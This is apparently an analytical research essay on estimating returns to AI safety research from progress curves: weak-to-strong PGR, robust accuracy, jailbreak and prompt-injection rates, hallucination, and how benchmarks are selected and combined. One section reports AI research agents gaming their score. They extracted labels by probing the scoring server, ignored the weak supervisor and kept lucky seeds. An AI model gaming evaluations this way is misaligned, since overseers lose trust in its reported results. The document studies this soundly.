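They test all three models on questions with known answers and calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

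PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student gets 72 percent and the ceiling model gets 80 percent. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

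A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot. A model that can write complicated code can probably also detect, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels mainly have to specify the task. But too much training on those labels also teaches the student its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero.

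Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable when the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, a student model's score of 72 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An error of that size changes PGR by 0.07 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.7 if the gap is 2 points.

### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. The table shows results for plain training on weak labels and for the method that helped most on each task.

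| Task | PGR with plain training | Most helpful method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence: up to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
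| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The ChatGPT task is the closest to how developers actually align models, and plain training did worst on it.

The confidence method changes what the student learns from. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, writes its simplest form as

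loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own best guess)

CE, or cross-entropy, penalizes predictions that differ from a label, and α sets how much weight the student's own predictions get. The student can therefore keep a high-confidence answer even when the supervisor's label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

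EleutherAI repeated the experiment with smaller open models. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, but none of the group's changes to the training reliably helped. The confidence method did better on 16 of the 21, but the improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI had also seen little benefit from it with models of that size.

It is still unclear how PGR changes as the gap between supervisor and student grows, which matters because future systems may be far more capable than people. In OpenAI's tests, PGR rose with the size of the student on the language datasets and fell on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily on an image task as the gap widened. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and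 to overtraining on its labels.

Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same formula, but their scores form a progress curve only if the models and data stay the same. OpenAI reached nearly 0.8 in 2023, and two Anthropic researchers reached 0.23 at best in 2026, but with different models and data.

### Nine AI agents on the same problem

The 0.23 score was the human baseline in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on whether AI agents can do alignment research. The experiment used two small open Qwen models and a dataset of chat answers that people had compared in pairs. Two of the researchers reached that score after spending seven days tuning four existing methods.

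The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could invent methods, train models and share its findings and code with the others. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model fees and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

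The two researchers had a narrower job than the agents, because they only tuned methods from earlier papers. Some of the agents' ideas were simple enough that a person might have found them with more time. One method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

How the researchers organised the agents also mattered. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which means a little under 0.7.

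### Attempts to game the score

The agents found several ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor.
- On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped the solutions by which AI model had written them, because some models were right more often.
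- Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

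Even honest agents could overfit, because they kept choosing methods by their score on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and results on new data are better evidence.

### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding questions. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much weaker for code.

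A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct doubtful labels, but on the production data these preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely.

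The agents did better with a production model in a later study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten other problems with existing tests, including deception, jailbreaks and hallucination. Most of the work was on small open models, and the score for each test has the same form as PGR:

share of gap closed = (after − before) / (best possible − before)

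In the production trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score in an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 chose the training data using the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

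Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for the small models. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. The human ideas were also a weak baseline on three of the seven problems, where none improved the safety score without harming the model's general capabilities.

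Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours allowed on a problem would cost about $960 in fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also need computing power for training. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these attempts, the agent had re-run an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

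### The returns on 800 hours

Wen and colleagues recorded both the improvement and the effort behind it, and the other six measures lack such a record. Raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 took 800 agent-hours and cost about $240 per hundredth of a point.

Calculating r, the number of times the result doubles when cumulative effort doubles, also requires knowing how much effort came before the agents started. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours. Adding 800 agent-hours brings the total to 912, an increase of about three doublings. Over the same period, the PGR doubled about twice. The unrecovered share of the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.03, which is 4.7 halvings.

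| Earlier effort | r if the result is PGR | r if the result is 1 / unrecovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 112 hours by the two researchers | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| The same hours at $150 each, with all effort counted in dollars | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 112 hours plus 10,000 hours of earlier research | 19 | 43 |

The 10,000 hours (about five researcher-years) are only an illustration, but the calculation should include some such figure because both the people and the agents built on published work. The first row also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's. Good records of one project are therefore not enough to estimate r, even to within a factor of ten.

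The last column is also very sensitive to overfitting. If the agents' true PGR were 0.90 instead of 0.97, the 1.5 in the first row would fall to 1.0.

The record can't be extended much either, because a PGR of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement.

### A clean score for a stand-in problem

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training partly because it is unusually well suited to automation. An agent can test an idea on small models in hours and get a single number as the result. Most alignment problems don't allow this, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

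A clear score doesn't guarantee fast progress either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent agents to find a training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. The task was in capability research, but the result shows that 0.97 is not typical for agents with a number to optimise.

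Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which the real problem lacks. If people can't judge a superhuman system's work, they can't train a ceiling model on correct labels or calculate how much of the gap they have recovered. EleutherAI argues that developers would still need a way to check the result that is more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than the experiment. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could learn to copy human mistakes more easily than a large model copies a small one's. Second, the large models in the experiment were pretrained on plenty of human work on similar tasks, which may have made their knowledge easier to bring out, while a superhuman system's most important knowledge may not appear in anything people have written.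 Either difference would make PGR higher in the experiment than in reality.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the risk grows if agents begin to design scores like performance gap recovered (PGR) as well as optimise them. People devised PGR and can explain its faults. If an agent devised a score with a less obvious fault, every later project that optimised that score would inherit the fault.

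## How the curves compare on common scales

The seven measures differ in ways that limit how far anyone can compare their curves. In the table, an adversary adapts if it changes tactics when the defence changes.

| Measure | What it counts | Best possible score | Does an adversary adapt? | Has the test changed? | Effort published with the scores | Direction and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
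| Robust accuracy | Attacked images that a classifier still gets right | About 90% | Partly, through outside attacks | No | Some computing power | Up 30 points in six years, then flat |
| Attack success rate | Goals for which an attack works | 0%, plus judge errors | Rarely | Yes, in 2026 | None | Down fast at some developers |
| Time and money to break safeguards | Hours or dollars per universal jailbreak | No limit except the tester's budget | Yes in the UK tests, no on the leaderboard | Too new to say | Chip-hours for one release | Up about 40-fold in six months |
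| Hallucination rate | False or unsupported answers | 0%, plus detector errors | No | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | None | Down in large steps |
| SAE reconstruction | Internal activity that the SAE reproduces | About 80% with 32 active features | No | No, but researchers added other measures | Some computing power | Up in 2024 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Test runs with misconduct | 0% | The tested model may hide misconduct | Often | None in researcher-hours | Down steeply on each test |
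| Performance gap recovered | Share of the gap that a student model closes | 1 | No, though AI agents gamed the score | Each study uses its own models | Hours and dollars for one project | 0.23 to 0.97 in five days |

The steepest curves tend to come from the newest tests. Safety may be improving faster in those subfields, but the early results on a new test also include the easy gains. Robust accuracy rose by almost 11 points a year in its first two years, so a chart that stopped in 2020 would have made robustness look like a fast-moving field.

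### The same change on different scales

Which curves look fast depends on whether you measure progress in percentage points, as most people do, or by how many times the failure rate has halved.

| Measure | Change | Time | Points | Halvings of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 44.04% to 73.71% | 6 years | 30 | 1.1 |
| Jailbreak success, lowest average | 59.2% to 16.8% | 1 year | 42 | 1.8 |
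| Prompt-injection success, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 5.5% to 2.0% | 2 months | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Time to break safeguards | 10 minutes to 7 hours | 6 months | – | 5.4 |
| Hallucination rate, Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 88% to 50% | 3 months | 38 | 0.8 |
| Reckless actions, Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 25.0% to 0.8% | 5 months | 24 | 5.0 |
| Performance gap recovered | 0.23 to 0.97 | 5 days | 74 | 4.7 |

For the time needed to break safeguards, the last column counts doublings. The table omits SAE reconstruction because the size of its gain depends on how many active features the SAE may use.

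The hallucination rate fell by more points than the rate of reckless actions, but the rate of reckless actions went through six times as many halvings. The success rate of prompt injection hardly changed in points, but it went through more halvings in two months than the error rate of image classifiers did in six years.

Counting halvings suits a race model better. Someone who faces thousands of attacks a day cares how many get through, and a fall in the attack success rate from 5.5 to 2.0 percent stops nearly two thirds of the attacks that used to work.

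Near zero, though, small errors in the test have a large effect on the number of halvings. If the judge's mistakes added one percentage point to both prompt-injection rates, the true fall would be from 4.5 to 1.0 percent, or 2.2 halvings instead of 1.5.

### Returns for robust accuracy

Robust accuracy has the longest record on one test, so its curve is the best one for estimating r, the returns to research effort. The highest reported score is 75.28 percent, but that entry fell below 73.71 percent on re-testing. The table gives results for both scores, with the remaining gap measured from either 100 percent or 90.46 percent, the estimated human score.

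| Change from 44.04% (2018) | To 73.71% | To 75.28% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| Halvings of the error | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Halvings of the gap to 90.46% | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| r from the error, if effort doubled four times | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| r from the gap, if effort doubled four times | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| r from the error, if effort doubled twice | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| r from the gap, if effort doubled twice | 0.74 | 0.81 |

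The effort figures in this table are assumptions. Four doublings would mean 16 times as much cumulative work in 2024 as in 2018, and two would mean 4 times as much. Choosing between them changes r by a factor of two. Using a ceiling of 90.46 percent instead of 100 percent raises r by about a third, and accepting the disputed score raises it by about a tenth. Better records of effort would therefore improve the estimate more than better measurements of robustness.

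The gap to the ceiling is the better of the two scales. In the scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same proportion each time computing power doubles. They also found that accuracy under attack falls in a nearly straight line as the loss rises. So each doubling should remove the same share of the gap to the ceiling. It would remove a smaller and smaller share of the gap to 100 percent, but only because part of the error can't be removed.

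### Records of effort

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) put the literature on attacks and defences at over 1,000 papers in August 2019. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that Carlini's running list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. The literature therefore doubled at most 3.8 times in six years, so the four-doubling rows are close to this estimate.

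The best robust accuracy rose from 59.53 to 73.71 percent over roughly the same period. If we measure effort by the number of papers, r is at least 0.16 when calculated from the error and at least 0.23 when calculated from the gap. The earlier estimate, which used data from a shorter period, was similar at about 0.2.

Waseda University has since added 2,806 papers, but the record has not changed. Including these papers lowers the two estimates to 0.15 and 0.22. But many of them are not about image classifiers. The entries for August 2026 include attacks on robots, poisoned document collections and prompt injections against AI agents. The growth in papers therefore overstates the recent growth in work on this problem, which makes the estimates of r too low.

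Most of the papers are also about attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counted 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on this kind of attack at two major security conferences in 2023. Defences made up about one paper in six, much the same share as in the larger list. A low share of defence papers doesn't bias r if the share stays constant, because r depends on how many times the effort doubled, not on its size. If the share fell, defence work grew more slowly than the list, and the true r is higher.

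Technical staff at AI safety organisations grew by about 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2025, to roughly 600 people. At that rate, effort doubles about 1.7 times in six years, which is closer to the two-doubling rows. But this count is a poor guide to work on image classifiers, because it misses many university researchers and the organisations in it concentrate on language models and interpretability.

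Counts for individual subfields are vaguer. The Shallow Review website lists papers and full-time staff for each research agenda. For work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, which bears on tests of misaligned behaviour, it gives 17 papers and between 10 and 100 staff. That range spans more than three doublings, so two such entries a year apart could not show whether the effort had grown. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of the topics.

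**Computing power.** The scaling law also gives a value of r for computing power alone. In the version fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues, the exponents are 0.24 for the size of the network (α) and 0.23 for the amount of data (β). If both grow in the best proportion, the removable loss depends on the training computation C as follows:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.12)

This makes r about 0.12, so halving the gap would take more than 300 times as much computation. If the same law held throughout, computation alone would have had to grow about 6,000-fold to produce the whole improvement since 2018.

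Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found an even lower return in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks, and the best accuracy grew only as C^0.01, where C is computing power. At that rate, doubling computing power would raise a network's accuracy from 60 percent to about 60.4 percent, while the law fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues implies a rise to about 62.4 percent.

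Much of this difference probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 100 million to fit their law. Even for computing power, which is easier to count than ideas or labour, the estimated return depends heavily on which other inputs grow with it.

The 2024 record is a rare case where the gains from better methods can be separated from the gains from more computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues compared their work with an earlier network that scored 70.69 percent. They reached 71.59 percent with the same amount of computation and 73.71 percent with a larger budget. Better use of the same computation therefore accounts for 0.9 points of the 3-point gain, or a little under a third.

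They also matched the earlier score with 20 percent less computation. That saving is a useful measure of progress because it has no ceiling and leaves out the effect of bigger budgets.

The effort figures for language models mostly cover single projects. OpenAI spent 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks before one release, which gives an amount of effort but no growth rate. The weak-to-strong experiment recorded 800 agent-hours, but its r depends on how much earlier work is counted. Paper counts for jailbreaks or sparse autoencoders would have the same weakness as those for image classifiers, because companies build most safeguards and don't have to publish their work.

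### Sudden steps

Several curves moved little and then jumped when developers adopted a defence that already existed. Hallucination rates fell when developers taught models to abstain, and FAR.AI says weaker developers could copy the leaders' defences against jailbreaks. Such a jump makes r too high if the study period is short.

Suppose the 40-fold rise in the time needed to break safeguards came while the field's cumulative effort grew by 20 percent. The result would have doubled 5.3 times for about a quarter of a doubling of effort, so r would be about 20. If the time needed then stayed the same for six months while effort grew by another 20 percent, r for those months would be zero. Over the two periods combined, r would be about 10.

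None of these figures describes a steady return. An estimate from a period between jumps is too low, but people are more likely to publish and cite periods that contain a jump, so published figures probably overstate returns. A longer series with several jumps would reduce this bias, provided it also counts the research that made each defence possible.

### Replaced tests

A new test is usually harder than the one it replaces, so joining raw scores from the two tests into one curve hides progress and makes r too low. For example, joining the scores from before and after Vectara's switch to longer articles would have made the best hallucination rate appear to rise almost fivefold.

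A better method is to run the same model on both tests, then add the halvings in failure rate up to that model on the old test to the halvings after it on the new one. Suppose the best failure rate on an old test falls from 40 to 5 percent, which is three halvings. The model with the 5 percent rate fails 30 percent of a new test, and a later model lowers that to 15 percent, for a total of four halvings. Joining the raw scores would show a fall from 40 to 15 percent, or only about 1.4 halvings.

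This method assumes that a halving on the new test is worth as much as one on the old test, and it requires someone to keep the old test running. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that 137 had stale code repositories. Only 7 counted as popular, so most tests are unlikely to attract results from many developers for years.

Tests that use the same name for a measure are not necessarily comparable either. Solanke found that some benchmarks count every success in the attack success rate, while others merge successes that use the same strategy or grade them by severity. If a developer switched between these definitions, the curve could rise or fall without any change in the model.

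New tests can also make r too high. A test built around a known failure, like the one for blackmail, nearly always shows steep improvement, and the record of effort never includes the work of finding that failure.

### Gains that disappear

If a defence scores well only because the attack was weak, r is too high. Carlini gives an example in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*. He and two colleagues studied a set of defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that the vast majority only hindered standard attacks, without improving robustness.

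Some gains shrink even without a stronger attack. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a training method whose published score was 63.58 percent, but their version scored 59.92 percent, even though they had carefully checked their code and settings. They suspect that such methods depend on small details of the setup.

The size of this bias depends on how hard other people have tried to break the defence that set the record. At the top of RobustBench, accepting the disputed 75.28 percent raises r by only about a tenth. For defences that only their designers have tested, the whole gain may be false.

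Language models make such errors harder to catch. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence may filter outputs in much the same way as the judge scores them, so it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Developers also update many models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat the original test.

Stronger evaluation can bias r downwards too. If attackers improve between two tests, the newer model faces a harder test than the older one did. Reviewers may also reject sound defences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes one that a conference rejected in 2020 because reviewers suspected it only made attacks harder to design. The paper argues that such suspicion may discourage further work.

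The table lists other biases that appear in the seven records.

| What happens | Effect on estimated r | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research supplies better models or data | Too high | Image generators and robust accuracy |
| The score leaves out lost usefulness | Too high | Models that refuse legitimate requests |
| Models recognise tests or hide misconduct | Too high | Google's penalty on written reasoning |
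| The count of effort leaves out earlier work | Too low | Weak-to-strong training |
| Few people still try to beat the record | Too low | Robust accuracy since 2024 |
| Test errors make a perfect score impossible | Too low | Attacked images that no longer match their labels |

These biases don't reliably cancel out. For robust accuracy, the largest biases are probably borrowed inputs and recent neglect, which work in opposite directions. For misaligned behaviour, the largest known biases mostly make progress look faster than it is.

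### What a usable series would need

Testers should keep the same tasks and scoring or, when they change them, run several models on both versions so the results can be linked. Solanke recommends that each benchmark publish what its measure means, who or what judges the answers, and how it combines the results. A series of safety scores also needs a check on usefulness. NESSiE, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, gives full credit only if a model withholds forbidden information and also provides the permitted information in a matching case, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

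*On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive evaluation, because no single strategy would have broken all the defences it examined. Rando and colleagues add that people still find the strongest attacks on language models more reliably than automated methods. A good time series therefore needs skilled attackers for every new model, and their skill will change over time.

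Testers could correct for this by attacking an old model again in each round. Suppose a team breaks a model in 10 minutes, and a year later a better team breaks the same model in 5. If the new team needs 7 hours to break the latest model, its safeguards are 84 times as strong as the old ones. Comparing the 7 hours with the first team's 10 minutes would give only 42 times. This correction works only if the developer keeps the old model available and unchanged.

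To know the ceiling, testers need to find out how many of the remaining failures are real. For image classifiers, people labeled 2,629 attacked pictures. For language models, people would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each new model.

**Recorded effort.** In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time and what the company uses its computing power for. They consider headcount and computing power fairly easy to report, while time-tracking would need new software and raises privacy concerns. Governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. To be useful here, the figures would have to separate safety from capability research and be broken down by subfield.

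A series also needs enough readings to show what normal progress looks like. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose detecting unusually fast progress in AI capabilities by measuring progress, establishing the usual trend, and testing whether a new model departs from it. The same procedure would help to tell a sudden step in safety from a lasting change in returns. It can't yet be applied to the UK institute's jailbreak times, because two readings are too few to establish a usual trend.

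Robust accuracy comes closest to meeting these conditions. It has a fixed test, outside attackers and an estimated ceiling, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that none of the popular robustness benchmarks accounts for the resources used in training. RobustBench's maintainers could ask contributors how much working time and computing power they used, but they would also need to ask about experiments that never reached the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10^22 operations across 238 training runs, roughly ten times what their record network needed, so counting only that network would leave out most of the computation.

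## Whether these subfields can represent alignment research as a whole

With good records of effort, a modeller could estimate r, the returns to research effort, for each of the seven subfields. But a race model needs a value of r for all of alignment research, most of which has no score. To estimate that value from the subfields' progress curves, the modeller has to argue that the measured parts resemble the rest, or at least know how they differ.

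### The case for using the curves

Modellers have no better basis for an estimate than these seven subfields. In Jones's model, optimal spending on safety can be large or zero, depending on a figure that Jones had to assume. Even a biased estimate based on real subfields would give critics something to check and correct.

The subfields are also varied, from resisting attackers to supervising more capable models. If problems this different had similar returns, it would be reasonable to expect similar returns from the problems nobody has measured.

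Several of the scores improve when people work on them. Training against covert actions cut their rate about 30-fold, and developers' effort seems to explain why the same model is much harder to jailbreak on some topics than on others.

Even a biased sample could provide an upper limit. If a clean score makes research easier, returns in the measured subfields might be the most anyone should expect from the rest. That limit would be useful because it would rule out the most optimistic race models.

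### Selection

Researchers mostly build benchmarks for risks they already understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risk and how well they understood it.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Fixed lists of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Known but poorly understood | Automated searches for new versions of known attacks | 33 |
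| Understood in other fields but rarely tested as a safety problem | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. About two thirds test a model on single exchanges, though many of the failures that worry safety researchers would happen during long tasks. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate, but coding errors are very unlikely to explain an imbalance this large.

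Solanke found a similar pattern among 195 benchmarks. The best-known ones mostly cover risks that have long been easy to study, while several risks that matter in real use have only newer or more specialised tests. English is the only language in 165 of the 195.

Better benchmarks could fill some of these gaps, but part of alignment research may not suit benchmarks at all. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, such as lowering a model's rate of reward hacking, people can answer most questions with one metric. In "normal science", they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they never observe whether they were right. Carlsmith's examples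 from alignment include identifying threats, clarifying what agency is, and judging whether all the evidence about a system makes a good case that it is safe.

All seven curves come from the "number go up" group. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy are widespread and hard to resolve. If researchers can't agree on which results to build on, extra researchers probably add less, so r for conceptual work may be well below r for work that can be scored.

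However, conceptual questions sometimes become empirical ones. In 2018, researchers were proposing ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, but they could not yet test most of the ideas. AI agents can now run experiments on weak-to-strong training in hours. Carlsmith also argues that empirical work can improve conceptual work, for example by testing methods that help people judge difficult arguments. He expects safe superintelligence to need more conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual breakthroughs, and that those systems could then help with the remaining research.

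This reply makes the measured subfields more relevant, since they may include most of the work that comes first, but it doesn't make them representative. The conceptual questions that become testable are presumably the ones that were easiest to turn into tests, so the same selection occurs whenever new questions become testable.

One way to check whether the measured subfields represent the others is to see whether results in one predict results in another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models. One benchmark scored how little of a harmful task an agent completes, another how well it resists prompt injections, and a third how well it judges records of what other agents did. The three ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first at not completing harmful tasks, last at recognising harmless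 records as harmless, and second to last at resisting prompt injections. It may have come first partly because the harmful-task benchmark counts failed attempts as safe.

Wang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two of the benchmarks with only seven models, but it vanished (+0.02) with 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Seven subfields are also a very small sample, so a pattern in their returns could easily be accidental.

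These results compare models' scores, not returns to research, so they are only indirect evidence about r. Still, if a model's score in one area of safety is such a weak predictor of its score in another, there is not much reason to expect an r measured in one area to apply elsewhere.

### Confounding with capability

A safety score can rise because models have become more capable. For example, models may hallucinate less because they know more. This can have a large effect on the estimate of r. If a score improves by 40 percent a year while safety effort grows by 20 percent a year, the simple estimate of r is 2. The table shows how that estimate changes if capability research alone would have changed the score, assuming the growth rates are additive.

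| Effect of capability research alone | Contribution of safety research | r |
|---|---|---|
| +30% a year | 10% a year | 0.5 |
| None | 40% a year | 2 |
| −10% a year | 50% a year | 2.5 |

The correction can go either way. If greater capability makes a problem worse, a flat curve can hide a lot of successful safety research.

*Safetywashing*, the largest study of this problem, scored the general capability of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and measured how closely those scores tracked the results of common safety tests. Around half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. The table shows the tests closest to five of the seven measures. A higher test score always means a safer or more accurate model.

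| Measure | Nearest tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Gradient attacks on ImageNet classifiers | −0.42 |
| Attack success rate | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Hallucination rate | TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Harmful choices in text adventures; flattery | −0.50; −0.67 |
| Performance gap recovered | Two question sets used to study supervision | +0.78; +0.89 |

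Hallucination is the measure most at risk of reflecting general capability rather than progress in alignment. The supervision figures seem more affected by capability than they are, because the performance gap recovered compares a student with a ceiling model of the same size, which removes much of the effect of capability. On the other three measures, more capable models tended to do worse, so capability alone did not raise their scores.

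In most later tests, too, more capable models are not necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to act harmfully, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. This is consistent with the UK institute's finding that capability explained little of the variation in resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues scored models on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary tasks, but at +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks and −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to +0.34 and −0.16. The estimates are uncertain enough that both changes may be noise, but that uncertainty also means the relationship is not stable enough to use as a fixed correction.

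The researchers don't even agree on what counts as capability. PropensityBench measures capability by a model's rating in LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safetywashing* includes an earlier version of the same rating among the alignment tests it questions.

This defence of the curves also has a more basic limit, because a low correlation across models doesn't prove that safety research deserves all the credit. The correlation shows whether more capable models are safer, but r depends on what caused the improvement over time. Among image classifiers, for example, higher ordinary accuracy did not bring greater robustness, but better image generators still raised robust accuracy. Better capabilities can also contribute when safety researchers use a stronger language model to write training data or search for attacks.

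### Aggregation

Even with seven perfect estimates of r, we would still need to turn them into one figure for safety, and that figure would depend heavily on how the parts combine. Suppose safety has three parts, where refusing harmful requests and resisting prompt injections each work with probability 0.9, and detecting a model that is deceiving its developers works with probability 0.2.

| Change | Mean | Product | Minimum |
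|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| First part rises to 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Both strong parts rise to 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Weak part rises to 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Weak part rises to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

The probability that all three parts work is the product if they fail independently, and the minimum if their failures overlap as much as possible. A summary score would be the mean, which isn't the probability of being safe in either case.

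Adding 0.1 to either the first part or the weak part raises the mean equally, but it raises the product by 11 percent if added to the first part and 50 percent if added to the weak one. If only the two strong parts have scores, their failure rates could halve repeatedly, giving a very high r, but the probability that everything works would never rise above 0.20. A race model that used this r for the whole field would predict rapid progress that could not happen.

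The best answer to this objection is that safety measures can back one another up. If any one of the three parts is enough to prevent a disaster, the probability of staying safe is

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.992

so the weak part hardly matters. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, and nuclear power stations rely on it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, the risk is still 10 percent, and nine of them add nothing.

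Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If there is a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all ten protections, the total risk is at least 1 percent, however many more protections the developer adds.

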